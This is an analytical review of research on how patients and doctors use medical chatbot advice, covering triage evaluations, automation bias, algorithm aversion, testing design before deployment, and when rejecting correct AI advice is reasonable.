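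The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will too. A model that asks good questions could reduce the first loss. The second loss depends on whether the model states its conclusion clearly enough for a worried person to pick it out. The participants were also healthy volunteers acting out a script, and a real patient might describe her pain more fully or be too frightened to describe it well.

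Patients may leave out some of the missing detail because they believe they are writing to a machine. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health*, in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. The researchers led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports for the supposed chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for the doctor. The effect also appeared among people who had the symptoms at the time. The headache scenario shows that leaving out one word can change the advice, so a reduction of about a tenth in length may matter unless the missing words are padding. The researchers suggest that chatbots should show users an example of a good report and ask for missing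 details.

### Tests without patients

Testing with people is slower than running a model through a set of questions, so developers have a reason to look for a substitute. Bean and colleagues tried two. For one, they scored the same models on 236 medical licensing exam questions that matched the ten scenarios. The exam scores were largely unrelated to users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

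The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. They also behaved too uniformly: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult when choosing a response, and did not predict which they would find difficult when naming conditions. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the chatbot's benefit and learned little about where to improve it.

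The dispute over ChatGPT Health shows another difficulty with tests that leave out the patient. OpenAI launched this version of its chatbot in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including advice on how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added findings such as blood results. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether a friend had said the problem was nothing serious, which produced 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

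The result that attracted most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 responses came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

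Counting all six emergencies together would reduce the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency among its real users, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers picked. The test is much better evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled patients who were getting worse but did not yet look critically ill. High scores need the same caution. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six LLMs, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a system that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

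Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the exam-like format produced much of the failure. The prompt limited the model to a single-letter answer and the information in the message, and prevented it from asking questions. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five other models on 17 scenarios they had written with the help of LLMs. Overall accuracy rose from 63.6% in the exam format to 70.1% with messages like those a patient might type.

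The answer format had a much larger effect on their asthma case. They gave each model the same clinical details 50 times, asking it to choose one of the four letters in 25 runs and to answer in its own words in the other 25.

| Correct recommendation of emergency care | Four letters | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
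| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is strong evidence that a test format can make a model look dangerous when its ordinary advice would be sound, but weaker evidence about why ChatGPT Health failed. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried the original prompts, letters included, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care all 32 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 16 times. Removing the exam instructions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. ChatGPT Health's explanations also supported its choice to advise waiting. In the asthma case, its explanation included an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but treated this as insufficient proof of respiratory failure. The prompt could have influenced the explanation as well as the letter, but it doesn't look as if the format forced ChatGPT Health to put emergency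 advice in the wrong category.

The format also can't explain the most worrying result, which concerned suicide. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show people at risk a banner with a crisis line. When a patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the same message also included normal blood results, the banner appeared in none, although both versions used the same four-letter format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not have checked this, because they tested the underlying models and the banner is part of the product.

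The two teams also disagree about what would happen with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because patients leave out information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that in a real conversation the model can ask for the missing details. Bean and colleagues' experiment favours the first view, at least for models from 2024. Its participants could talk to the chatbot for as long as they liked, yet relevant conditions came up much less often than when the model had the full scenario.

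Newer models seem to make fewer triage errors when researchers test them alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. An organisation could reasonably use figures like these to decide which model to test with patients, but they don't show how well patients would do using it.

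### Doctors using AI advice

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors get more out of an LLM than patients do, even though doctors know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a poor suggestion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a more encouraging trial. Ninety-two doctors made treatment and testing decisions in five written cases based on real patients, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. Access to the model raised doctors to about its own level, with no sign that they improved on it. Markers gave points for good content but did not deduct any for wrong content, which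 favours longer answers. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. A separate rating of possible harm found little difference, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

A more structured way of using the model may help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that assessed each case separately from the doctor, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed. They used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial that found no significant benefit. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment before giving their own scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterwards, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and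 fell in 12. Some of the seven-point gain might have come from taking a second look, because no group reconsidered its answers without the AI.

In none of these trials did doctors with AI clearly beat the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern across 106 experiments in many fields. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and occurred where the AI alone was better than the people. A hospital that keeps its doctors in charge can still benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* cites meta-analyses from 2026 which found that LLMs improve doctors' average performance on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the effect varies and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

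An average can also hide harm to particular patients. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions before and after seeing advice from an LLM that cited medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time (Schemmer and colleagues' relative AI reliance). When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (relative self-reliance).

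The doctors would have done better by always following the LLM, because they rejected its advice 61 times when it was correct and 31 times when it was wrong. On the same questions, the LLM alone was right about 87.5% of the time. In six of the 23 cases where doctors abandoned their original answer, wrong advice can't have been the reason, because the LLM had agreed with their correct answer.

Doctors were more willing to follow the LLM when they thought a citation supported its advice, whether or not the advice was right. When they thought at least one source supported correct advice, they adopted it in 76.9% of the cases they had got wrong, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But when they thought a source supported wrong advice, they kept their own correct answer in only eight of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 otherwise. These last two groups are small, and the researchers did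 not randomly assign the citations, so something else about the questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a hospital that looked only at the 12-point rise in accuracy would have missed the risk that convincing citations could make the LLM's errors more dangerous.

If a model is usually right, an ordinary trial contains few examples of bad advice. Researchers can insert errors deliberately, as Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult GPT-4o if they wished, and about 70% did. One group received advice without errors and the other received advice containing clinically significant mistakes. Doctors exposed to the flawed advice had significantly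 lower diagnostic scores, so neither training nor the freedom to ignore the chatbot fully protected them. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. A third group without AI would have allowed the researchers to measure the two effects separately.

All these doctors worked on written questions, but Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested an LLM during real appointments in a study published with OpenAI in 2025. The system read clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in whether they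 said they felt better. The reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and the system may have improved the notes more than the care. This is still the most relevant of these studies for a clinic considering similar software, because it tested the system with busy clinicians treating ill patients.

### A minimum test before deployment

Before offering a health chatbot to patients, an organisation should compare people who use it with people who use whatever they normally would. Participants should resemble the intended users in age, education and confidence with technology. They should describe the problem in their own words rather than paste in a prepared case. The main result should be what they decide to do, and decisions to seek too little care should be counted separately from decisions to seek too much.

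Saving the conversations lets the organisation find out where users go wrong.

| What to check in each conversation | What a failure here suggests |
|---|---|
| Did the user give enough information? | The chatbot needs to ask for missing details |
| Did the right advice appear? | The model lacks knowledge or misread the message |
| Did the user's decision match that advice? | The user overlooked, misunderstood or rejected it |

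If 43% of people choose the right response without the chatbot, the organisation needs about 390 responses per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53% with it. The organisation also needs a separate test, covering many different emergencies, to check for rare, dangerous errors. Even if users respond correctly to 60 out of 60 different emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Repeating two scenarios 32 times each, as in the main ChatGPT Health test, gives much less assurance than testing 64 different scenarios.

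When the advice is about something like whether to start blood-pressure tablets, a test before launch cannot run long enough to show whether users go on to have strokes. The organisation can still ask users after the conversation how much the tablets would reduce their risk and what side effects they might have. A patient who now believes that the tablets will certainly prevent a stroke has misunderstood the advice, even if every sentence in it was correct.

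A test with doctors should record each doctor's answer before and after the advice, so the organisation can calculate both reliance rates. The test should also include some deliberately wrong advice, but only about invented patients, and a group of doctors who reconsider their answers without AI.

This testing does not have to be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected their data in under eight weeks. Staff and software cost extra. If the results are good, a small supervised trial with real patients should follow. The organisation should decide in advance which results would stop the launch. One reasonable rule would be to stop if chatbot users choose too little care in emergencies more often than the control group does, even if the chatbot improves their average score.

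## Finding out why people reject correct advice

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept a wrong answer 61 times despite correct advice from an LLM. The count doesn't show why. Some doctors may have distrusted machines, and others may have had no way to tell that the advice was right. An organisation needs to know the reason before it tries to change anything. A campaign to raise trust in AI would not help a doctor who already trusts it but worries about her colleagues' opinion, and it could harm a patient who had a good reason to refuse.

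### Experiments on preferring a person or a machine

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015. In their five experiments, participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example forecasts of how well applicants to a business school would do on the course. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make forecasts, some watched the person, some watched both and some watched neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A hospital that demonstrates an accurate but imperfect system to sceptical staff could therefore make them more sceptical.

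Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or the popularity of a song, and could revise them after receiving advice. In six experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters. The forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and this made their estimates less accurate.

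The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail, and many could blend its estimate with their own instead of choosing between them. A specialist using an LLM in her own field is more like the people who resisted algorithmic advice, because she has expertise, would otherwise rely on her own opinion, and probably remembers the system's last mistake.

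Patients also resist medical AI because they worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to them, according to *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), which calls this worry "uniqueness neglect". The researchers offered students a free stress assessment and told them that the provider had been right in 82–85% of past cases. When the provider was a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when it was a computer. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, which cites these figures, adds that most people in the research preferred a human provider even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported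 a doctor's decision.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering medicine, law, driving and war. Participants objected to machines making moral decisions in all four fields, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They still objected when the decision turned out well, so better accuracy alone would not have satisfied them. Limiting the machine to an advisory role made it more acceptable but did not remove the objection.

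For moral advice, the resistance seems much milder. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes an experiment in which people rated how useful advice on ethical dilemmas was. When they could see who had written it, they rated a human expert's advice 0.28 points higher than the AI's on a seven-point scale. When they couldn't, the AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Both averaged around 5. People who would not let a machine make a moral decision may still find its opinion useful.

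Lu, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the conflicting results with a meta-analysis of 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025). They argue that people tend to prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human.

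| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | Preference for AI (forecasting share prices) | Preference for a person (diagnosing skin cancer) |
| AI seems no more capable | Preference for a person | Preference for a person |

Both conditions concern perceptions. A patient may refuse an AI that is more accurate than her doctor because she believes that a skin-cancer diagnosis depends on her circumstances, when the image contains almost everything that matters. Advice on blood-pressure tablets falls into the same cell of the table, though her belief is more justified there because the right choice depends partly on how much she minds the side effects. The framework predicts that many people will refuse in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from sensible ones.

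Lu, Qin and colleagues also found that studies of attitudes produced more favourable results for AI than studies of behaviour, so surveys are likely to overstate how many people will follow the advice. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which counts against the idea that familiarity with technology will remove it.

Recent American surveys suggest that most patients accept AI in their care if a doctor is involved. Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria dos pacientes não segue orientações de saúde feitas por IA* (2026) reports a survey of 1,185 adults, in which 57% preferred a quick AI reply for tasks such as booking appointments and renewing prescriptions. For medical questions, two-thirds would rather wait up to 48 hours for a doctor or nurse to check the AI's answer, and 63% would not accept an unchecked one. Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors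 With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 5,330 adults, in which 56% were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could overrule it. Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimate patients' openness to AI, since only 36% thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule.

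### What changes when advice carries an AI label

Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by giving everyone the same advice and changing only who appears to have written it. Reis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, with two studies totalling 2,280 participants. They presented medical advice as the work of a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. Whenever the label mentioned AI, participants considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

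The result for the joint label appears to conflict with the surveys because the two used different comparisons. The surveys, in which a doctor's involvement made people much more comfortable, mainly compared AI checked by a doctor with unchecked AI, while Reis and colleagues compared checked AI with a doctor working alone. A clinic that adds medical review to its chatbot may therefore win over many patients who would still prefer a doctor's answer.

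The stated source of advice can have a reliable but small effect on how people judge it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants read health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the story should take it. Whether the advice seemed intuitive affected its credibility about as much as the source did. People may therefore resist correct but counterintuitive advice whatever its source.

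Doctors' reactions to the label vary more. *Do as AI say*, published in 2021, describes an experiment in which doctors examined chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of it deliberately inaccurate. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but doctors with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Inaccurate advice reduced diagnostic accuracy under both labels, even among the radiologists. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, published two years later, reports that doctors rated advice labelled as AI higher than advice labelled as a radiologist's. All the advice in that experiment was correct, which may have contributed to the higher ratings.

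By October 2026, labelling advice as AI-generated may have stopped affecting whether doctors accept it in at least one setting. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source the researchers named. This is a short news report, so it deserves less weight than the published experiments, and "nearly identical" means little unless the study was large enough to detect a moderate gap. Equal adoption rates also don't show that the doctors used good judgement, because doctors who followed every recommendation would produce the same result. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that doctors will reject advice simply because a machine wrote it.

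Lay people can also trust AI too much, particularly when they don't know they are reading it. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab that compared doctors' answers to medical questions with accurate and inaccurate answers from an AI. Participants, who did not know the source of any answer, trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' and found AI answers more thorough and easier to understand. On average, they rated the inaccurate AI answers, which contained errors or inappropriate recommendations, about as highly as the doctors' answers.

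An AI label can lower trust in an answer while the answer's fluent style raises it, whether or not the answer is right. Explanations can strengthen the effect of fluent style. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that LLM explanations improved lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors in the same study did not lose accuracy when the AI was wrong.

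Other doctors have been less resistant, even to wrong advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two examples. In the trial in Lahore, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an LLM's advice. Doctors averaged 73.3% when three of the six suggestions contained errors and 84.9% when none did. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, the accuracy of 457 American clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased predictions.

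Some apparent over-reliance is coincidence, though. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and doctors couldn't see its suggestions, their diagnosis still matched its wrong one in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, and much of the agreement would probably have occurred without the AI.

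### Colleagues' opinions

A doctor may believe that an AI system is accurate and still avoid it because of how using it would look. Yang, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, in August and September 2024. Each read about a doctor who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The doctor made the same recommendation in all three versions, but in one she did not use AI, in another she used it as her main aid in reaching the decision, and in the third she used it only to verify her own decision.

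| Average rating of the doctor | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience she provides (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated the doctor's skill nearly a point lower when she used AI to verify a decision, and more than two points lower when she used it as her main aid. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and rated a version customised for their institution higher (4.96). Colleagues' opinions matter to a doctor's career because patients often can't judge a doctor's quality and depend on other clinicians for referrals.

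Part of the penalty may be for needing help rather than for using AI. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who asked for any kind of advice seemed less competent, and their own experiment did not include a doctor who phoned a specialist or consulted a textbook. The participants were also volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, and they judged a stranger from a short description. They might be more forgiving of a colleague whose work they knew.

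Patients can also think less of a doctor who consults AI. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with a chatbot playing a human doctor. The doctor then asked an AI system for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, but when it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason not to consult the AI in front of a patient, especially in the difficult cases where it is most likely to disagree.

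Doctors nonetheless use AI in large numbers. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports a study of OpenEvidence, an American service that answers medical questions with an LLM and cites published research. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 556,200 doctors sent it 172.1 million questions. In a sample of questions, 33.1% of those from doctors concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Doctors often asked about subjects outside their specialty.

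These figures are compatible with a reputational penalty, because a doctor can consult a website without telling anyone. They also don't measure how often doctors followed the answers. If colleagues' opinions mostly affect visible use, doctors will be more reluctant to accept advice in a shared record or a team meeting than on a private screen. A hospital that counted only the use colleagues can see would underestimate how much its staff rely on AI.

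### Missing feedback after an override

Doctors may also fail to learn how good an AI system is because they never see what would have happened if they had followed it. *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, from Neuroscience News, summarises a mathematical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of ESMT Berlin. In the model, a decision-maker supervises a machine on a series of similar tasks, such as deciding whether to do a biopsy. She makes the best choice she can for each patient and updates her opinion of the machine as results come in. But she gets a result only if she acts, so without a biopsy she doesn't find out whether the machine was right.

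Suppose a dermatologist and an AI disagree about 40 moles. The AI recommends a biopsy for 20 that she considers harmless, and advises against one for 20 that she considers suspicious. If she follows her own judgement, she biopsies only the 20 she considers suspicious. The results will show her any cancers the AI would have missed, but not those that only the AI would have caught, because she left those moles alone. Such a cancer may be discovered years later, perhaps at another hospital, and nobody will tell her that the AI had flagged the mole.

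De Véricourt and Gurkan show that, in some conditions, a decision-maker never settles whether the machine is better than she is, so she keeps considering its advice and overruling some of it. She can also come to believe that the machine is better when it is not. Frequent overrides are therefore weak evidence of hostility to machines, since an open-minded person with incomplete records might do the same.

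The model proves that the problem can occur, but an experiment would be needed to establish how common it is. Real dermatologists see some patients again and attend meetings where colleagues review missed cancers, so they learn more than the decision-maker in the model. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose a lot of confidence in a machine when they see it make mistakes. If they also can't see the machine's successes, as in the example of the moles, the two effects could reinforce each other.

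### When refusing correct advice is reasonable

Rejecting correct advice can be reasonable. Whether a decision is reasonable depends on the evidence available at the time, and the user usually learns that the advice was correct only afterwards, if at all. Suppose a stranger on a train tells a patient to stop taking her tablets, and a month later they are recalled. The stranger was right, but she had no reason to follow his advice when he gave it. Similarly, a researcher who already knows the answers can't conclude that people were irrational just because they rejected correct advice.

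One reply is that an AI system, unlike the stranger, can have a track record. If it has been right in 95% of similar cases, a user who knows this has a reason to comply before seeing the result, provided her case resembles the earlier ones. When advice takes decades to show results, there is often no such record. Even when there is one, her reason to comply comes from the record and not from the correctness of the present advice, so it is just as strong in the 5% of cases where the system is wrong.

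A reasonable refusal can still do harm. A patient may sensibly turn down good advice to take tablets, and then have a stroke that the tablets would have prevented. The organisation has to give such patients better evidence, because urging them to be more trusting would also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

How good the record needs to be depends on the costs of each error. Let p be the chance that the AI is right when it disagrees with the user about a yes/no question. She gains G if she switches to its answer and it is right, and loses L if she switches and it is wrong. Switching is worthwhile on average only if

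p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (L + G)

In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier to define reliance, the AI was right in 200 of the 300 disagreements, so p is 67%. If a wrong switch does five times as much harm as a right switch does good, the break-even point is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Because p is below that, the user does better to reject the AI's advice unless she has further evidence. The last column below shows the total result if she follows the AI in all 300 disagreements, counting each right switch as a gain of one.

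| Loss from a wrong switch, relative to the gain from a right one | Break-even chance that the AI is right | Result of 200 right and 100 wrong switches |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 17% | +180 |
| Equal | 50% | +100 |
| Twice | 67% | 0 |
| Five times | 83% | −300 |
| Ten times | 91% | −800 |

Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice often do different amounts of harm. Suppose a woman with a sudden, severe headache is about to go to hospital and a chatbot tells her to lie down in a dark room. Following the advice spares her an evening in a waiting room if it is right, but she may die of a bleed in the brain if it is wrong. She would need to be almost certain that it was right before staying at home.

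This also limits what the argument can justify. If the woman plans to stay at home and the chatbot tells her to go to hospital, wrongly following the advice is now the less serious mistake. A ratio of five becomes one-fifth, and she should go even if the chatbot has only a one-in-five chance of being right. The argument therefore supports rejecting reassurance and accepting warnings, so it can't justify rejecting both.

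Weighing harm against benefit in the same way changes the verdict on the dermatology doctors. They would have given more right answers by always following the LLM, because only the LLM was right in 171 cases and only the doctor in 48. But if a wrong switch does five times as much harm as a right one does good, always following the LLM scores 171 − 240, or −69. The doctors' selective approach, with 110 right switches and 17 wrong ones, scores 110 − 85, or +25, so they would have been right to be selective. This conclusion depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, which nobody in the experiment measured.

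Further evidence about when an AI is right can help a user more than a higher average accuracy. Suppose she learns that the 300 disagreements fall into two recognisable groups. The AI is right in 135 of 150 ordinary cases (90%), but in only 65 of 150 unusual ones (43%). If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as following correct advice does good, she should follow the AI in the ordinary cases and reject its advice in the unusual ones. Her result is then 135 − 75, or +60, compared with zero if she always rejects the advice and −300 if she always follows it, even though the AI is no more accurate than before.

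The calculation assumes that she must choose immediately between her own answer and the AI's, but often she can ask someone else. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that patients whose doctor disagreed with an AI rarely sided with the AI, and that most asked for clarification, reconsidered the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation or saw another doctor. When a wrong decision would have serious consequences and a second opinion takes a day, asking for one is usually better than accepting or rejecting the AI's advice immediately.

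A more serious difficulty is that people may misjudge p and L. The professional forecasters who ignored good algorithmic advice presumably thought their expertise justified doing so, but they became less accurate. The break-even formula shows when refusal would be reasonable given a person's beliefs about p and L, but those beliefs may be unreasonable.

### Private information, conflicts of interest and responsibility

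Users often know something that the AI does not. A patient who faints whenever her blood pressure drops has good reason to reject a chatbot's recommendation of stronger blood pressure tablets if it never asked about fainting. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports a small study in which nine primary care doctors left their original plan unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones. In the specialist cases, their adherence to recommended practice rose from 30.2% to 60.4% after they saw the AI's suggestions. The doctors seem to have relied on the AI more in cases they knew less about, as people with calibrated trust would.

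Those doctors also had practical reasons to turn down suggestions. An LLM can list every textbook test, but a doctor has to spread tests over several visits and save expensive ones for patients who are likely to benefit. A marker comparing the doctor's plan with a guideline might record a missing test as rejected correct advice when the doctor intended to order it the following month.

People can claim to have private information when they don't. The students who avoided a computerised stress assessment may have felt that their circumstances were special, but that feeling doesn't show which way the advice is wrong. It is fair to ask users to name the fact that the AI missed and explain how it changes the answer, as the patient who faints can. Experienced doctors sometimes can't put what they have noticed into words, so the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, but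 an organisation can check whether a doctor's unexplained refusals turn out well more often than they would by chance.

A second adviser is another source of private information, and it can turn people against good human advice. In the field experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients used a chatbot before seeing their doctor. Doctors who saw more of these patients reported clearer descriptions of symptoms and smoother conversations, but both doctors and patients reported lower compliance with the doctors' advice. Compliance measures can't show whether this harmed anyone, because that depends on how often the chatbot was right and the doctor wrong.

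Conflicts of interest give users a different reason for doubt. Suppose an insurer offers a chatbot that recommends the cheaper of two drugs to nearly everyone. A patient who gets that recommendation learns almost nothing about which drug suits her, because she would have got it whichever drug was better. She may reasonably reject it even if the cheaper drug is better for her. A high accuracy score would not resolve her doubt if it came mostly from patients for whom the cheaper drug was clearly right. The relevant cases are patients who would do better on the more expensive drug, since their interests conflict with the insurer's.

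Human advisers have conflicts of interest too, so the patient has to compare the chatbot with the human advice available to her. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may be no more impartial than the insurer. In the survey that Folha de Pernambuco describes, people who reported discrimination in medical settings were more open to AI answers, perhaps because they trusted human advisers less. A conflict of interest is a reason to give advice less weight or to check it elsewhere, but it justifies ignoring the advice completely only if the adviser would have said the same thing regardless of the facts.

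Being held responsible for a decision can give someone good reason to reject AI advice even when following it would be better for the person affected. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, lists "defensive rejection" among the ways accountability rules can distort people's use of AI. Suppose that wrongly following an AI and wrongly rejecting it would harm a patient equally, so she is better off if her doctor follows it whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The doctor expects much more blame for following an AI against his own judgement than for making an ordinary mistake, which makes wrongly following it five times as bad for him as wrongly rejecting it. He will therefore reject the advice unless it is at least 83% likely to be right. When the likelihood is between 50% and 83%, rejecting the advice protects him but is worse for the patient on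 average.

People who reject advice because they fear blame can have good reasons. A doctor who must answer for a decision needs to understand it, and an official who is legally required to give reasons can't cite a score she can't explain. Holding one person responsible also encourages careful checking, which would disappear if everyone could blame the software. But if people are blamed much more for one kind of error than for another, and the difference in harm doesn't justify this, the organisation's rules are causing the refusals, and better advice will not stop them.

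Some people reject correct AI advice on principle. Irlenbusch notes that resistance to AI can express concern for agency or dignity rather than a mistake about accuracy. A patient may want a human to tell her whether further treatment is worthwhile, and she is entitled to that preference even if it leads to a slightly worse decision. Users have a weaker justification for refusing on someone else's behalf. A doctor's dislike of machines doesn't entitle him to withhold a better diagnosis from a patient who would have welcomed it.

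### Telling the causes apart

Any of these explanations could account for a low rate of adopting correct advice, but an organisation can design tests to tell them apart. Tests that misstate the source of the advice should use invented cases, because deceiving real patients would be wrong and could endanger them.

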